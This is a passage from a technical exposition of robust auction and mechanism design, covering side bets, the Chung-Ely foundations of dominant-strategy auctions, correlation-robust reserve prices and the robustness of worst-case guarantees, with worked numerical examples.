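This can achieve extraction that is otherwise impossible. In the earlier example, three types give two states the probabilities (0.6, 0.4), (0.5, 0.5) and (0.4, 0.6), and have rents of 3, 1 and 3. With ordinary fees, the outer types keep at least 4 between them. Suppose instead that the seller puts one of two fee schedules for the middle type in a sealed envelope. One charges 11 in the first state and pays out 9 in the second, and the other pays out 9 in the first and charges 11 in the second. The middle type expects to pay 1 under either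 schedule. Each outer type would expect to pay 3 under one schedule and receive 1 under the other, and considers only the worse case. A flat fee of 3 is therefore no worse for the outer types than the envelope, so the seller can charge them that fee and take every rent.

This trick doesn't require convex independence. The types only need to have different beliefs, because a bet with zero expected value for one type and nonzero expected value for the others will deter the others once it might run in either direction. The seller still can't separate types that share a belief. The trick also fails with ordinary bidders, because an outer type who thinks the two schedules are equally likely expects to pay only 1 and gain 2.

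It also makes it more important that the seller know beliefs exactly. Suppose the middle type's true belief is (0.51, 0.49). One of the hidden schedules then has an expected cost of 1.2, more than the rent of 1, so the middle type stays away. An error in the other direction has the same effect. With an ordinary bet, an error in one of the two directions would leave this type better off.

Bose and Renou (2014) and Di Tillio, Kos and Messner (2017) study ambiguity-averse participants who are unsure about parts of the mechanism. Bose and Daripa (2009) instead use bidders' existing ambiguity about rivals' values. As Lopomo and colleagues describe the result, the seller can take almost all the surplus from maxmin bidders with ε-contaminated beliefs, even though their values are independent. The mechanism is a modified Dutch auction, in which the price falls until somebody accepts. The best single-round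 auctions leave a rent to all but the lowest types.

A simplified Dutch auction shows why several rounds help. Suppose the price falls in steps of 0.01, and at each step a bidder fears that a rival is about to accept with probability at least 0.1. A bidder who would gain m by accepting now expects at most 0.9 × (m + 0.01) from accepting at the next step instead, so waiting can be better only if m is below 0.09. The bidder therefore accepts within about 0.1 of their value, and smaller steps would bring the price closer to that value. In the two-bidder example, this would let the seller earn more than 1.5 at r = 0. Myerson's ceiling doesn't rule this out, because it assumes that bidders weigh the risks of waiting by a single known probability.

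## Auction rules that ignore what bidders believe

All the side bets so far need the seller to know something about bidders' beliefs. The average-price rule earns 1.5 in the two-bidder example at every r without that knowledge. Many economists recommend rules of this kind for practical use. But a seller who is unsure what bidders believe could instead ask them, and it isn't obvious why ignoring their beliefs should be better.

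### The Wilson doctrine

A fact is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. In 1987 the economist Robert Wilson praised game theory for analysing trading rules, which really are common knowledge, but criticised it for treating one trader's probability assessments of another as common knowledge too. He hoped for a "successive reduction in the base of common knowledge required" for practical work. *Foundations of Dominant Strategy Mechanisms* (Chung and Ely, 2004) opens with this passage. Economists call this goal the Wilson doctrine and have mostly applied it by requiring dominant-strategy or ex post incentive compatibility.

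Chung and Ely find it puzzling that a seller who is unsure what bidders believe would use an auction that ignores those beliefs, since a seller who knows less has more reason to ask questions. The seller could ask bidders for their beliefs and, if unsure what they believe about each other's beliefs, ask for those too. Taken to its limit, this reasoning would have each bidder report an infinite list of beliefs about beliefs, whereas a second-price auction requires only a single bid from each.

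### Payoff types and belief types

Bergemann and Morris (2005) gave one justification for ex post rules. They split an agent's type into a payoff type and a belief type. The payoff type is whatever the agent knows that affects how much anyone values an outcome, which in a private-value auction is just the bidder's own value. The belief type is the agent's beliefs about the others' payoff types, about their beliefs, and so on. Bergemann and Morris asked when a goal that a designer can achieve whatever the agents' belief types can also be achieved with an ex post incentive compatible rule.

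If the designer wants one particular outcome for each combination of payoff types, requiring a rule to work for all beliefs is equivalent to requiring ex post incentive compatibility. A rule that works for all beliefs must work for an agent who is certain of the others' payoff types. That agent's average over the others' types has only one term, so the Bayesian inequality is the ex post inequality. Applying this to every combination of types the agent might be certain of gives all the ex post constraints. The equivalence also holds if the designer fixes only who gets what and lets payments take any value. Bergemann and Morris call such environments separable.

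The equivalence can fail when the designer would accept more than one outcome. Suppose Ann is either willing or unwilling to join a project. If she is willing, the designer finds versions a and b equally acceptable, and if she is unwilling, there must be no project. A willing Ann gets a payoff of 2 from one version and −1 from the other. Only Bob knows which is which, and he prefers the one that is worse for her. The designer can let Ann choose. If she thinks a is the better one for her with probability p, she expects 3p − 1 from a and 2 − 3p from b. The larger of these is at least 0.5 for any p, so this works whatever she believes.

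No ex post rule can do the same without randomizing. If the rule picks the version that Bob says suits Ann, he lies. Any other rule gives her the wrong version in some case, and in that case she would do better to claim she was unwilling. Letting Ann choose works because her choice depends on her beliefs, which an ex post rule cannot use. Bergemann and Morris also found such failures in some settings where payments must add up to zero.

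Their theorem implies that asking bidders about their beliefs doesn't enlarge the set of allocations a seller can achieve under all beliefs. But a seller who wants revenue cares about the payments themselves, and the theorem leaves open whether asking could bring in more money.

### Beliefs that make side bets worthless

When bidders' types are independent, the seller loses nothing by ignoring their beliefs. *On the Equivalence of Bayesian and Dominant Strategy Implementation* (Gershkov, Goeree and colleagues, 2012) proves that with independent, one-dimensional private types, every Bayesian incentive compatible mechanism has a dominant-strategy counterpart that gives each type the same expected payoff. When types are correlated, a seller who ignores beliefs can lose the whole gain from side bets, which is 0.225 at r = 0.1.

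Chung and Ely study a seller who knows the joint distribution of values, perhaps from past auctions, but has no reliable information about bidders' beliefs, which nobody observes. The seller in the previous section was unsure of r but assumed that bidders knew it. A dominant-strategy auction earns the same whatever bidders believe, while any other auction may earn more under some beliefs and less under others. A cautious seller will prefer the dominant-strategy auction only if every alternative does no better than it under at least one possible set of beliefs. Chung and Ely prove a stronger result for a large class of value distributions, that there is a single set of beliefs under which no auction beats the best dominant-strategy one.

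In the two-bidder example these beliefs are simple. At r = 0.1 they are as follows.

| Bidder's value | Chance of a high rival in the seller's data | Chance the bidder assigns |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 55% | 55% |
| 1 | 45% | 50% |

If high bidders are right about the correlation but low bidders overlook it, the bets designed for r = 0.1 fail. A low bidder who thinks the odds are even expects to lose 0.11, and so stays out of the auction.

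No other bet does better. Suppose the seller starts from an auction in which low bidders just break even, and adds a bet for any bidder who reports 1. That bidder pays x if the rival is high and y if the rival is low, where either amount can be negative.

1. Low bidders expect to pay ½x + ½y, so they accept only if this is zero or less.
2. By the seller's data, low bidders really pay 0.45x + 0.55y on average.
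3. The bet makes it more expensive for a high bidder to pose as low, by 0.55x + 0.45y. The seller can charge high bidders up to that much more.
4. Each value is equally likely, so the seller's gain per bidder is the average of the amounts in steps 2 and 3, which is ½x + ½y.

The seller's gain equals the low bidder's expected loss, so it can't be positive. A bet attached to the report of 2 doesn't help, because high bidders and the seller agree about the odds. The same argument holds for any r. Including the chances of winning, as in Myerson's bound, gives a revenue ceiling of 1.5 for every r ≥ 0, which the average-price rule reaches. For negative r the ceiling is 1.5 − r/2, and a fixed price of 2 reaches it.

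When a bidder can have more than two possible values, Chung and Ely give a bidder with value v the belief about the other bidders' values that the seller would hold after learning only that this bidder's value is at least v. The highest type's belief is therefore correct, and each lower type's belief is a weighted average of the correct beliefs for its own value and all higher values.

### The regularity condition

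Under these beliefs the seller can use bets to carry out any allocation, including one in which a bidder wins less often after reporting a higher value. A dominant-strategy auction can't carry out that kind of allocation, so Chung and Ely need a condition under which the seller wouldn't want one.

Myerson's virtual value can be extended to correlated values. The deduction has the same formula as before, but both probabilities are conditional on the others' values. In the two-bidder example at r = 0.1, a bidder with value 1 has a virtual value of 0.18 if the rival's value is low and −0.22 if it is high. A distribution is regular if a bidder whose virtual value is at least zero and at least as high as everyone else's has strictly the highest virtual value after the bidder's own value rises. Reporting a higher value then never lowers a bidder's chance of winning under the best allocation. With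 two bidders and two values each, every distribution is regular provided that each bidder's low value is below the other's high value. In general, a distribution is regular if values are affiliated, a strong form of positive correlation, and each bidder's distribution has a rising hazard rate, a standard assumption in auction theory.

Chung and Ely also show what happens without regularity. Bidder 1's value is 5 or 10 and bidder 2's is 2 or 4, with these probabilities:

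| | Bidder 1 has 5 | Bidder 1 has 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Bidder 2 has 4 | 1/6 | 0 |
| Bidder 2 has 2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The best dominant-strategy auction offers the item to bidder 1 for 10 and, if bidder 1 refuses, sells it to bidder 2 for 2. Its expected revenue is 6. Whenever bidder 2 values the item at 4, the seller knows that bidder 1 values it at 5, and selling to bidder 1 for 5 in those cases would raise expected revenue to 6.5. But bidder 2 could then win by reporting a value of 2 and would lose by reporting 4, so bidder 2 would never report 4.

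Here the seller can always do better by using beliefs, whatever those beliefs are. Bidder 2 with value 4 should be certain that bidder 1 has 5. If this type gives the value 10 a probability of 1/12 or more, the seller can profit from the mistake with a bet. If the probability is below 1/11, how the seller gains depends on what bidders with value 2 believe. If they all give the value 10 a probability of at least 3/13, their beliefs differ enough from those of the value-4 type for Cremer-McLean bets to separate the two groups. If some of them give it less than 3/13, they may be right that 10 is unlikely, as they are when bidder 2 knows bidder 1's value. The seller then gains by selling to bidder 1 for 5 whenever one of them appears. If they are wrong, the seller can bet against them. Chung and Ely prove that the extra revenue never falls below a fixed positive amount, so no view about bidders'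 beliefs could make the dominant-strategy auction the seller's best choice. They left open in 2004 whether the dominant-strategy auction might still have the highest guarantee in such cases.

Chen and Li (2018), in *Revisiting the foundations of dominant-strategy mechanisms*, extend the positive result from single-object auctions to general choices with private values. In Chung and Ely's auction, the binding incentive constraint is always the one that stops a bidder from claiming the next lower value, whichever allocation the seller wants. Chen and Li's condition, the uniform shortest-path tree, requires more generally that the binding constraints not change with the allocation. Types can then have several dimensions, as when a buyer has separate values for several goods.

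### When other people's information affects a bidder's value

With interdependent values, a bidder's willingness to pay depends on what others know, so dominant-strategy incentive compatibility is usually too demanding, and ex post incentive compatibility replaces it. *On the Foundations of Ex Post Incentive Compatible Mechanisms* (Yamashita and Zhu, 2021) shows that Chung and Ely's argument carries over, under a similar regularity condition, when interdependence is only cardinal, meaning that others' information never changes the ranking of a bidder's types by how much they value the object. If that ranking can reverse, which the paper calls ordinal interdependence, an ex post rule can be worse than some other rule under every possible belief.

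The 2018 version of Yamashita and Zhu gives an example. A seller can supply both of two buyers, and buyer 2 privately knows whether the state is 1 or 2. Buyer 1 is either type A, who values the good at 2 in state 1 and 1 in state 2, or type B, who values it at 1 in state 1 and 2 in state 2. Type B is twice as common. The best ex post rule charges buyer 1 a price of 1 in state 1 and 2 in state 2, so type A buys only in state 1 and gains 1.

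Type A gets this gain because it can pose as B. But posing as B also means buying in state 2, paying 2 for a good worth 1. If type A gives state 1 a probability y, the lie is worth only y − (1 − y), while the ex post rule leaves type A with y. Yamashita and Zhu construct a menu that takes part of the difference without the seller knowing y. At y = ½, type A pays 1.29 instead of 1 in state 1, and 0.29 instead of nothing in state 2. For every y strictly between 0 and 1, the seller collects more in both states.

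If type A is certain of the state, the menu brings in nothing extra, but the seller can use type A's prediction to set buyer 2's price. When type A is sure of state 2, in which buyer 2 values the good at 3 rather than 2, the seller raises buyer 2's price from 2 to 3 and fines type A more than 3 if the prediction is wrong. The seller then earns more under every belief, but the gain can be arbitrarily close to zero, so a seller who looks only at the lowest possible revenue would still be indifferent. Yamashita and Zhu note that the ex post rule is justified here under Chung and Ely's formal definition but not under their verbal description.

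*The Limits of Ex Post Implementation* (Jehiel, Meyer-ter-Vehn and colleagues, 2006) considers agents with interdependent values whose information has more than one dimension. It shows that, for typical value functions, the only deterministic ex post rules choose the same alternative whatever the agents report.

When a rule chooses between two sites for an airport, an agent's payment can depend only on the others' reports and the chosen site. Otherwise, the agent would report whatever made the payment lowest. Each agent must therefore be indifferent between the sites, after payments, at every combination of information where the choice switches. Since all agents must be indifferent along the same boundary, they must trade off one piece of information against another at matching rates, which happens only by coincidence.

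The theorem applies less to auctions than to public decisions. It assumes that an agent's own information always affects how much the agent prefers one alternative to another. Yamashita and Zhu note that this is reasonable for voting but usually false for private goods. A losing bidder, for example, may not care which rival wins. Requiring robustness only to slightly wrong beliefs doesn't remove the problem, and it can already force the seller back to ex post rules. Lopomo and colleagues report that Jehiel, Meyer-ter-Vehn and Moldovanu (2012) found a similar impossibility under ε-contamination.

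### A commission on disagreement

In *(No) foundations of dominant-strategy mechanisms* (2017), Tilman Börgers accepts Chung and Ely's theorem but questions what it justifies. Two auctions can earn the same in the worst case while one earns at least as much as the other under every belief and more under some. That auction dominates the other, and a seller has no reason to use a dominated auction. According to the summary of his result in Börgers, Li and Wang's *Undominated Mechanisms* (2024), every dominant-strategy mechanism in Chung and Ely's setting is dominated, because the seller can add side bets that bidders accept when their beliefs don't come from a common prior.

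A seller could run a dominant-strategy auction with three bidders and also let bidders 1 and 2 bet with each other on bidder 3's report. The loser pays 1.05, the winner receives 0.95, and the seller keeps 0.10. If bidder 1 thinks there is a 60% chance that bidder 3 will report a high value and bidder 2 thinks the chance is 40%, each expects to gain 0.15, so both accept the bet. No bidder's report affects their own bet, so truthful reporting remains a dominant strategy in the auction. If bidders 1 and 2 agree on the probability, they don't bet, and the seller loses nothing.

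Brooks and Du answer a broader version of this objection, which asks why a seller shouldn't build an auction that covers every possible belief. They think bidders could not play it as intended. The auction would need a bet for every belief, and bidders would have to coordinate on the behaviour meant for their situation. If they can't, equilibrium no longer predicts what they will do. This is a good argument against asking for infinite lists of beliefs, but a weak one against a simple bet with a commission.

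### If bidders share a prior

Commissions on bets disappear if bidders have a common prior, meaning that their beliefs come from one probability distribution, updated on what each has learned. Two such bidders can't both expect to gain from a bet on which they pay a total commission of 0.10, once each considers that the other wants to bet.

But Chung and Ely's worst-case beliefs don't come from a common prior either. Under a common prior, low bidders in the two-bidder example would be right on average, and they would put the chance of a high rival at 45% instead of 50%. Chung and Ely give a case in which the theorem fails if beliefs must come from a common prior. Bidder 1's value is 4 or 9 and bidder 2's is 5 or 11, with probability 1/10 that both are high and 3/10 for each other combination. The best dominant-strategy auction earns 7.1. If some low types of bidder 2 think bidder 1 is high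 with probability below 4/9, the seller earns more by selling to bidder 1 for 4 whenever one of those types appears. Those types are right on average under a common prior, so a price of 9 would bring in less than 4 on average. If there are no such types, a rule that includes a bet on bidder 1's value earns 7.2. The dominant-strategy auction is therefore not optimal under any common prior in this case. But the better auction depends on the prior, so the example doesn't show that any one auction earns more than 7.1 under all of them.

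Chung and Ely don't think this weakens their result. They doubt the common prior assumption and find it inconsistent to pursue Wilson's programme while insisting on it. They also say that their theorem sometimes holds under a common prior, especially when values are close to independent.

*Revenue guarantees in auctions with a (correlated) common prior and additional information*, a working paper from the Toulouse School of Economics, studies auctions where bidders share a prior but may also have other information. The two-bidder example shows how much this extra information can hurt a seller. Suppose the values are correlated only because both bidders have seen the same market news, which is equally likely to be good or bad. At r = 0.1, each bidder is high with probability 65.8% after good news and 34.2% after bad news, independently of the other.

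Since both bidders know the news, neither can learn anything more about the other's value from their own, so the seller can't profit from side bets. Myerson's bound applies separately to each kind of news. Averaged over the two, the most any auction can earn is 1.5 + √r/4 − r/4, or about 1.554 at r = 0.1. The 0.054 above 1.5 comes from good news, when high values are common enough that the seller should refuse to sell for less than 2. So a seller who can't rule out shared news of this kind can't guarantee more than 1.554, even though the bidders have a common prior and the seller knows r exactly. At r = 0.01 the limit is about 1.523, out of a surplus of 1.7475.

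### How much of the case survives

Chung and Ely's theorem and Börgers's objection both depend on bidders holding beliefs that don't come from a common prior. If the seller allows for such beliefs, a dominant-strategy auction has the highest guarantee in regular cases but is dominated by the same auction with a betting desk. If the seller rules them out, the desk earns nothing, and the theorem no longer holds in general. Neither assumption makes the dominant-strategy auction the only sensible choice, but the seller often gives up little by using it, as in the news example.

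Chung and Ely point out that in regular, symmetric cases the best dominant-strategy auction is an English auction with a suitable reserve price, in which the price rises until one bidder remains. In other settings, requiring dominant strategies can hurt the designer more. Börgers and Li (2018) observe that for many problems the available dominant-strategy mechanisms are few and unattractive to a designer who wants revenue or welfare. They propose a larger class of mechanisms, in which participants need a view about what others want but not about what others believe.

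The strength of the argument also depends on the correlation. The harmful beliefs in the two-bidder example differ from the correct ones by r/2, and only for low bidders. At r = 0.01, a low bidder with the harmful belief thinks the chance of a high rival is 50% when it is really 49.5%, and few sellers could rule that out. At r = 0.5, the bidder thinks it is 50% when it is really 25%. If a seller is confident that low bidders put the chance of a high rival at no more than 40%, and high bidders at no more than 80%, the seller can charge each bidder 0.15 when the rival reports 2 and pay out 0.10 when the rival reports 1. These terms are acceptable to everyone and raise revenue from 1.5 to 1.55. The seller doesn't need to know the bidders' beliefs any more exactly than this.

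## The best guarantee when any correlation is possible

A seller may know how often a bidder values the object at 2 without knowing anything about how the bidders' values are related. He and Li (2020), in *Correlation-Robust Auction Design*, think this is common. An online seller who can't tell which accounts belong to which people can still estimate the marginal distribution from a small random sample of buyers, but can't learn how different buyers' values are correlated. The joint distribution also contains far more numbers to estimate. With ten bidders and ten possible values, it assigns a probability to each of ten billion combinations, while the marginal distribution has only ten probabilities.

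When any correlation is possible, the ambiguity set contains every joint distribution with the known marginals. A mechanism's guarantee is its lowest expected revenue over this set, and the seller looks for the mechanism with the highest guarantee. Most papers on this problem consider only dominant-strategy mechanisms that never make a truthful bidder lose money, so the seller doesn't have to assume anything about what bidders believe. In the two-bidder example, the ambiguity set includes every r from −1 to 1.

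### Two auctions that fail at opposite ends

A second-price auction without a reserve earns the seller 2 if both bidders have high values and 1 otherwise, for an average of 1.25 + r/4. With a reserve price of 2, the seller earns 2 unless both bidders have low values, for an average of 1.5 − r/2.

| r | No reserve | Reserve of 2 | Reserve of 2 one time in three | Average-price rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
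| −1 | 1 | 2 | 1.33 | 1.5 |
| 0 | 1.25 | 1.5 | 1.33 | 1.5 |
| 1/3 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 1 | 1.33 | 1.5 |

Each auction alone guarantees revenue of only 1. Without a reserve, revenue is lowest when a high bidder always faces a low one. With a reserve, it is lowest when both bidders are low half the time. Raising r increases revenue without a reserve by half as much as it reduces revenue with one, so a seller who randomises and uses the reserve with probability 1/3 earns expected revenue of 4/3 at every r.

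The average-price rule guarantees expected revenue of 1.5. No mechanism can guarantee more, because the values may be independent (r = 0), and in that case Myerson's upper bound is 1.5 even for mechanisms that rely on bidders' beliefs. The case r = 1 gives the same limit, since the two values are then always equal and the expected surplus is the average value of one bidder, 1.5.

### Saddle points

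Economists usually picture this problem as a game against an imaginary opponent called Nature, who picks the joint distribution to make revenue as low as possible. A saddle point is a mechanism M* and a distribution π* such that neither side can do better by changing its choice alone:

Rev(M*, π) ≥ Rev(M*, π*) ≥ Rev(M, π*) for every distribution π in the set and every mechanism M.

The left-hand inequality means M* earns at least Rev(M*, π*) whatever the correlation. The right-hand inequality means no other mechanism earns more than this at π*, so none can have a higher guarantee. We can therefore prove that a mechanism M is a maxmin mechanism by finding one distribution at which no mechanism earns more than M's guarantee.

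In the two-bidder example, the average-price rule and r = 0 form a saddle point. If the seller can only choose reserve prices for a second-price auction, the saddle point is r = 1/3 and a reserve of 2 with probability 1/3. At that correlation both reserves earn 4/3, so the seller is indifferent between them. Bachrach and Talgam-Cohen (2022), in *Distributional Robustness*, explain why the worst case tends to produce this indifference. Expected revenue is linear in the seller's probabilities, so if one reserve earned more than another in the worst case, the seller would stop using the less profitable one.

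Bei, Gravin and colleagues (2019), in *Correlation-Robust Analysis of Single Item Auction*, use linear programming to compute the guarantee of any given mechanism. They assign each possible value v a credit λ(v) so that the bidders' credits never add up to more than the seller's revenue. Expected revenue is then at least the sum of the expected credits, which depends only on the marginal distributions. The guarantee equals the largest expected total that any such choice of credits can reach.

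Under the average-price rule, each bidder's credit is half their value, and the credits add up to the revenue for every pair of values. Without a reserve, the credits for values 1 and 2 can't total more than 1, because the seller collects only 1 when one bidder has the high value and the other has the low value. Each bidder has each value half the time, so the guarantee is 1.

### Values on a continuous scale

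Suppose two bidders each have a value spread evenly between 0 and 1. If their values always add up to 1, a second-price auction without a reserve earns only ¼ on average, and He and Li prove that no correlation gives it less. Myerson's reserve of ½ would be best if the values were independent, earning 5/12, but it guarantees only 5/16 when any correlation is possible. In its worst case, the values are either both above ½ or both below it, and when both are above, the highest values are paired with the lowest.

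The best fixed reserve is 1/3, which guarantees expected revenue of 1/3. He and Li do better by drawing the reserve uniformly at random between 0 and some number b. Suppose the two values are v₁ ≥ v₂, both below b.

- With probability v₂/b the reserve is below both values, and the winner pays v₂.
- With probability (v₁ − v₂)/b it falls between them, and the winner pays the reserve, which averages (v₁ + v₂)/2.
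- Otherwise the object stays unsold.

When neither value exceeds b, expected revenue is v₂²/b + (v₁² − v₂²)/(2b) = (v₁² + v₂²)/(2b). This sum has one term for each bidder, so its expectation doesn't depend on how the values are correlated. If a bidder's value is above b, we replace that bidder's term with b/2, and the sum still never exceeds the revenue. Adding the expected terms gives a guarantee of b − 2b²/3, which is highest at b = ¾, where it equals 3/8.

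He and Li also give the matching worst case. Half the time, the two bidders have the same value, which is below 3/4. The other half, one bidder's value is above 3/4 and the other's is below 3/4 and unrelated to the first. Every reserve from 0 to 3/4 earns exactly 3/8 against this distribution, and higher reserves earn less, so no reserve, fixed or random, can guarantee more than 3/8.

The construction extends to other marginal distributions if x·f(x) never falls as x rises, where f is the density, so the density can't fall faster than 1/x. The 2020 draft compared only reserve prices. The published version, *Correlation-robust auction design* (2022), shows that a random reserve has the highest guarantee among all standard dominant-strategy mechanisms, meaning those that sell only to the highest bidder or not at all.

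### More bidders

If all bidders always have the same value, the expected surplus is one bidder's average value, so no auction can guarantee more revenue than that, however many people bid. He and Li show that a second-price auction without a reserve comes close to this limit. With n bidders and values spread evenly between 0 and 1, it guarantees (n − 1)/(2n), which is 75% of the limit with four bidders and 90% with ten. For any distribution on that range, the shortfall from the limit is at most 1/n.

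In the worst case, one bidder has a value in the top 1/n of the distribution and all the others share the same lower value. Revenue depends only on the second-highest value, so giving the remaining bidders that same value uses up high values without raising the price.

The seller doesn't need to know the marginal distribution to use this auction, but the result assumes that all bidders have the same one and that values have a maximum. An auction with a fixed positive reserve never approaches the limit, because all the bidders' values might be below the reserve at once. The best fixed reserve for n bidders is less than 1/n of the highest possible value. He and Li suggest that this may help explain why reserves in real auctions are substantially lower than Myerson's theory recommends.

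### How far the optimality results reach

He and Li's theorem covers only standard mechanisms, in which no one but the highest bidder can win. A seller can sometimes gain by offering the object to another bidder, as in Chung and Ely's example with values of 2, 4, 5 and 10. *Correlation-Robust Optimal Auctions* (Zhang 2020) drops this restriction for two bidders. It shows that a second-price auction with a reserve drawn uniformly from 0 to the highest possible value v̄ has the highest guarantee among all dominant-strategy mechanisms, if the marginal distribution satisfies some regularity conditions and puts enough probability on v̄.

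This reserve corresponds to b = v̄, where the credits always add up to the revenue. The seller earns the average of v² divided by v̄, whatever the correlation. Zhang calls this full insurance.

An example shows why the distribution needs positive probability on the highest value. Suppose values lie between 1 and 2 and a bidder's value is at least v with probability 1/v, so it equals 2 with probability 1/2. A seller facing one bidder earns 1 from any price between 1 and 2. With two bidders, the random reserve guarantees 1.5. If their values are independent, every value below 2 has a virtual value of 0, and at least one bidder has value 2 with probability ¾, so the seller can earn at most 2 × ¾ = 1.5. This equals the guarantee, so independence is the worst case. The two-bidder example uses a two-value version of this distribution, which is why its worst case is also independence.

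For three or more bidders, Zhang returns to standard mechanisms. The best reserve is random and falls below x with probability (x/v̄) to the power 1/(N − 1), where N is the number of bidders. Its average is v̄/N, so it tends to be lower when more people bid. If the lump at v̄ is too small, the same formula applies with a lower maximum, like the ¾ in He and Li's example.

No simple formula is likely to cover every case. Bei and colleagues computed the best dominant-strategy auctions for a few small examples and found no reasonable way to describe them except by listing every outcome. They therefore studied sequential posted prices, where the seller approaches bidders one at a time with a take-it-or-leave-it price. The best such scheme achieves at least 1/4.78 of the highest possible guarantee. This bound is weak, but it holds even if bidders have different marginal distributions.

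If all bidders have the same marginal distribution and there are more bidders than possible values, posted prices are exactly optimal. The two-bidder example doesn't meet the second condition, since it has as many bidders as possible values, but posted prices still work there. The seller offers the object to the first bidder for 2 and, if that bidder refuses, to the second for 1. Only the first bidder's value affects the revenue, so the seller earns 1.5 at every r. The object always goes to a bidder with the highest value, but only the second bidder can pay less than their value.

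A seller might know something other than the marginals. The 2026 paper *Robust Mechanism Design with Anonymous Information*, for instance, supposes that the seller knows the distribution of the highest value among the bidders. A posted price then has the best possible guarantee, which holds under any correlation. In the two-bidder example, this seller would know how often at least one bidder is high, which determines r and the revenue from a price of 2.

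### One buyer and several goods

Gabriel Carroll introduced the approach in 2017 for a different problem, which Gravin and Lu describe in *Correlation-Robust Mechanism Design*. A seller has several goods and one buyer, and knows the distribution of the buyer's value for each good but not how those values are related. Without a worst-case criterion, such problems are notoriously hard, and the best scheme may involve complicated bundles. Carroll proved that pricing each good separately gives the seller the highest guarantee.

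Suppose there are two goods, and the buyer values each at 1 or 2 with equal chance. Whatever the correlation, pricing each good at 1 earns 2 for certain, and pricing each at 2 earns 2 on average. Selling only the pair for 3 earns 2.25 if the two values are independent and 3 if they always differ, but only 1.5 if they always match. No scheme can guarantee more than 2, because when the values always match, the buyer is willing to pay 2 or 4 for the pair with equal chance, and the seller faces an ordinary one-good problem with a best revenue of 2.

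Carroll's result depends on the buyer being able to use every good. *Escaping Cannibalization?* (2020) studies a buyer who wants only one, so lowering the price of one good can draw the buyer away from another. The best prices then no longer have the simple form that ignores correlation.

In *Knowledge-Based Mechanisms*, Zhang and Zhou (2025) ask more generally when a designer should ignore anything outside their knowledge. Their designer can assign probabilities to one part of people's private information but not to another. For example, a government might know how much people need housing and health care, but not how they would trade one off against the other. Letting them trade could match resources to preferences more closely, but the result would depend on trade-offs the government knows nothing about.

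Ignoring the unknown part is optimal if, for each value of the known part, there is one worst-case type whose incentive constraints are the hardest to satisfy. That is, if the best rule that ignores the unknown part satisfies the constraints of these worst-case types, it also satisfies those of every other type. The designer then could not do better even if only the worst-case types existed, so these types form the π* of a saddle point. The low bidder who overlooks the correlation in Chung and Ely's argument is such a type.

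Zhang and Zhou use the condition to extend Chung and Ely's theorem beyond single-object auctions. They also use it to show that forms of majority voting are optimal for choosing between two alternatives when the designer doesn't know what voters believe about each other. In an extension that covers Carroll's setting, they give an example in which separate treatment is no longer optimal when the designer can't use payments.

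### Just outside the assumed set

A worst-case rule protects the seller against every distribution in the ambiguity set, but the set is an assumption. Ball and Kattwinkel (2024), in *Robust Robustness*, show that some published guarantees can fail when the true distribution lies slightly outside it.

In the simplest example, a seller with one buyer knows only that the buyer's median value is 100. The seller can guarantee at most 50 in expected revenue, and only by charging 100, which the buyer accepts with probability at least one half. If the median is actually 99.99, the buyer's value might always be 99.99, and a seller charging 100 would earn nothing.

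Ball and Kattwinkel call a guarantee robust if it still holds approximately under every distribution close enough to the set. Two distributions are close if one can be turned into the other by moving a small share of probability anywhere, or by moving all the values slightly. He and Li had already shown that their best fixed reserve stays nearly optimal when a small share of probability moves. A slight shift in all the values is more dangerous because it can push many bidders across a threshold at once.

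Under the average-price rule, a small error in the assumed high value can cause a large loss of revenue. Suppose the high value is 1.99 instead of 2, but bidders can still report only 1 or 2. If the rival reports 2, a high bidder loses 0.005 on average by reporting 2 and nothing by reporting 1. If the rival reports 1, a high bidder gains 0.49 by reporting 2 and 0.495 on average by reporting 1. High bidders therefore always report 1, and revenue falls from 1.5 to 1 at every correlation.

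Ball and Kattwinkel prove that this is typical. In a broad class of problems with payments, if the worst-case distribution at a saddle point puts all its probability on finitely many points, the guarantee is either trivial or not robust. The best mechanism is tailored to exactly those points, often making people there indifferent, so a small shift can change everyone's choice. In the two-bidder example, the worst case has four points, one for each combination of values. Ball and Kattwinkel conclude that many worst-case mechanisms are simple because they are designed for an artificial distribution, so their simplicity is no sign that they are robust. The problem does not appear in a model that allows only the values 1 and 2, because no other values in that model are near 2.

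### What a safety margin costs

The seller can protect the average-price rule by setting prices as if the high value were 2 − m, for a small margin m. The winner then pays 2 − m if both bidders report high, 1.5 − m/2 if their reports differ, and 1 if both report low. A bidder whose value is at least 2 − m does best to report high. The seller earns 1.5 − m/2 at every correlation, so a margin of 0.01 lowers revenue by only 0.005. If the seller knows only that the high value is at least 1.99, no mechanism can guarantee more than 1.495, because that is the whole surplus when the two values always match and the high value is 1.99.

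Protection costs more if a few bidders might be much further off. As a general repair, Ball and Kattwinkel enlarge the ambiguity set to include every distribution within a fixed distance of it, then find the best mechanism for the larger set. The distance can be the average amount values would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. Any mechanism's guarantee then changes continuously with the distance, so it does not drop suddenly at the edge of the new set.

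Suppose each bidder's value may have moved by 0.01 on average, and for simplicity that only high values can move. With a margin of m, Nature has to lower a high value by just over m to make that bidder report low. It can therefore do this to a share 0.01/m of all bidders, up to the half with high values. Each such change costs the seller half the difference between the two prices, 2 − m and 1.

| Margin | Earned if the values are right | Guarantee if values may move by 0.01 on average |
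|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 1.495 | 1 |
| 0.05 | 1.475 | 1.285 |
| 0.14 | 1.43 | 1.369 |
| 0.30 | 1.35 | 1.327 |

The best margin is about 0.14, or fourteen times the average error. It raises the guarantee from 1 to 1.369 but costs the seller 0.07 if the seller's figures were correct.

Random reserves need no such margin. Ball and Kattwinkel show that a guarantee is robust for every possible ambiguity set exactly when the designer's payoff changes continuously with people's values. Zhang's uniform reserve meets this condition because its revenue, (v₁² + v₂²)/(2v̄), is continuous in the values. Revenue under He and Li's fixed reserve of 1/3 jumps at the reserve, but the guarantee is still robust because values are spread over a continuous range and almost none lie very close to the threshold. In the two-bidder example, a reserve drawn uniformly from 0 to 2 guarantees 1.25, and 1.24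 if the high value drops to 1.99. This avoids the collapse without requiring the seller to know where the values are, but when the average error is 0.01, the average-price rule with a margin of 0.14 still does better.

### When several rules have the same guarantee

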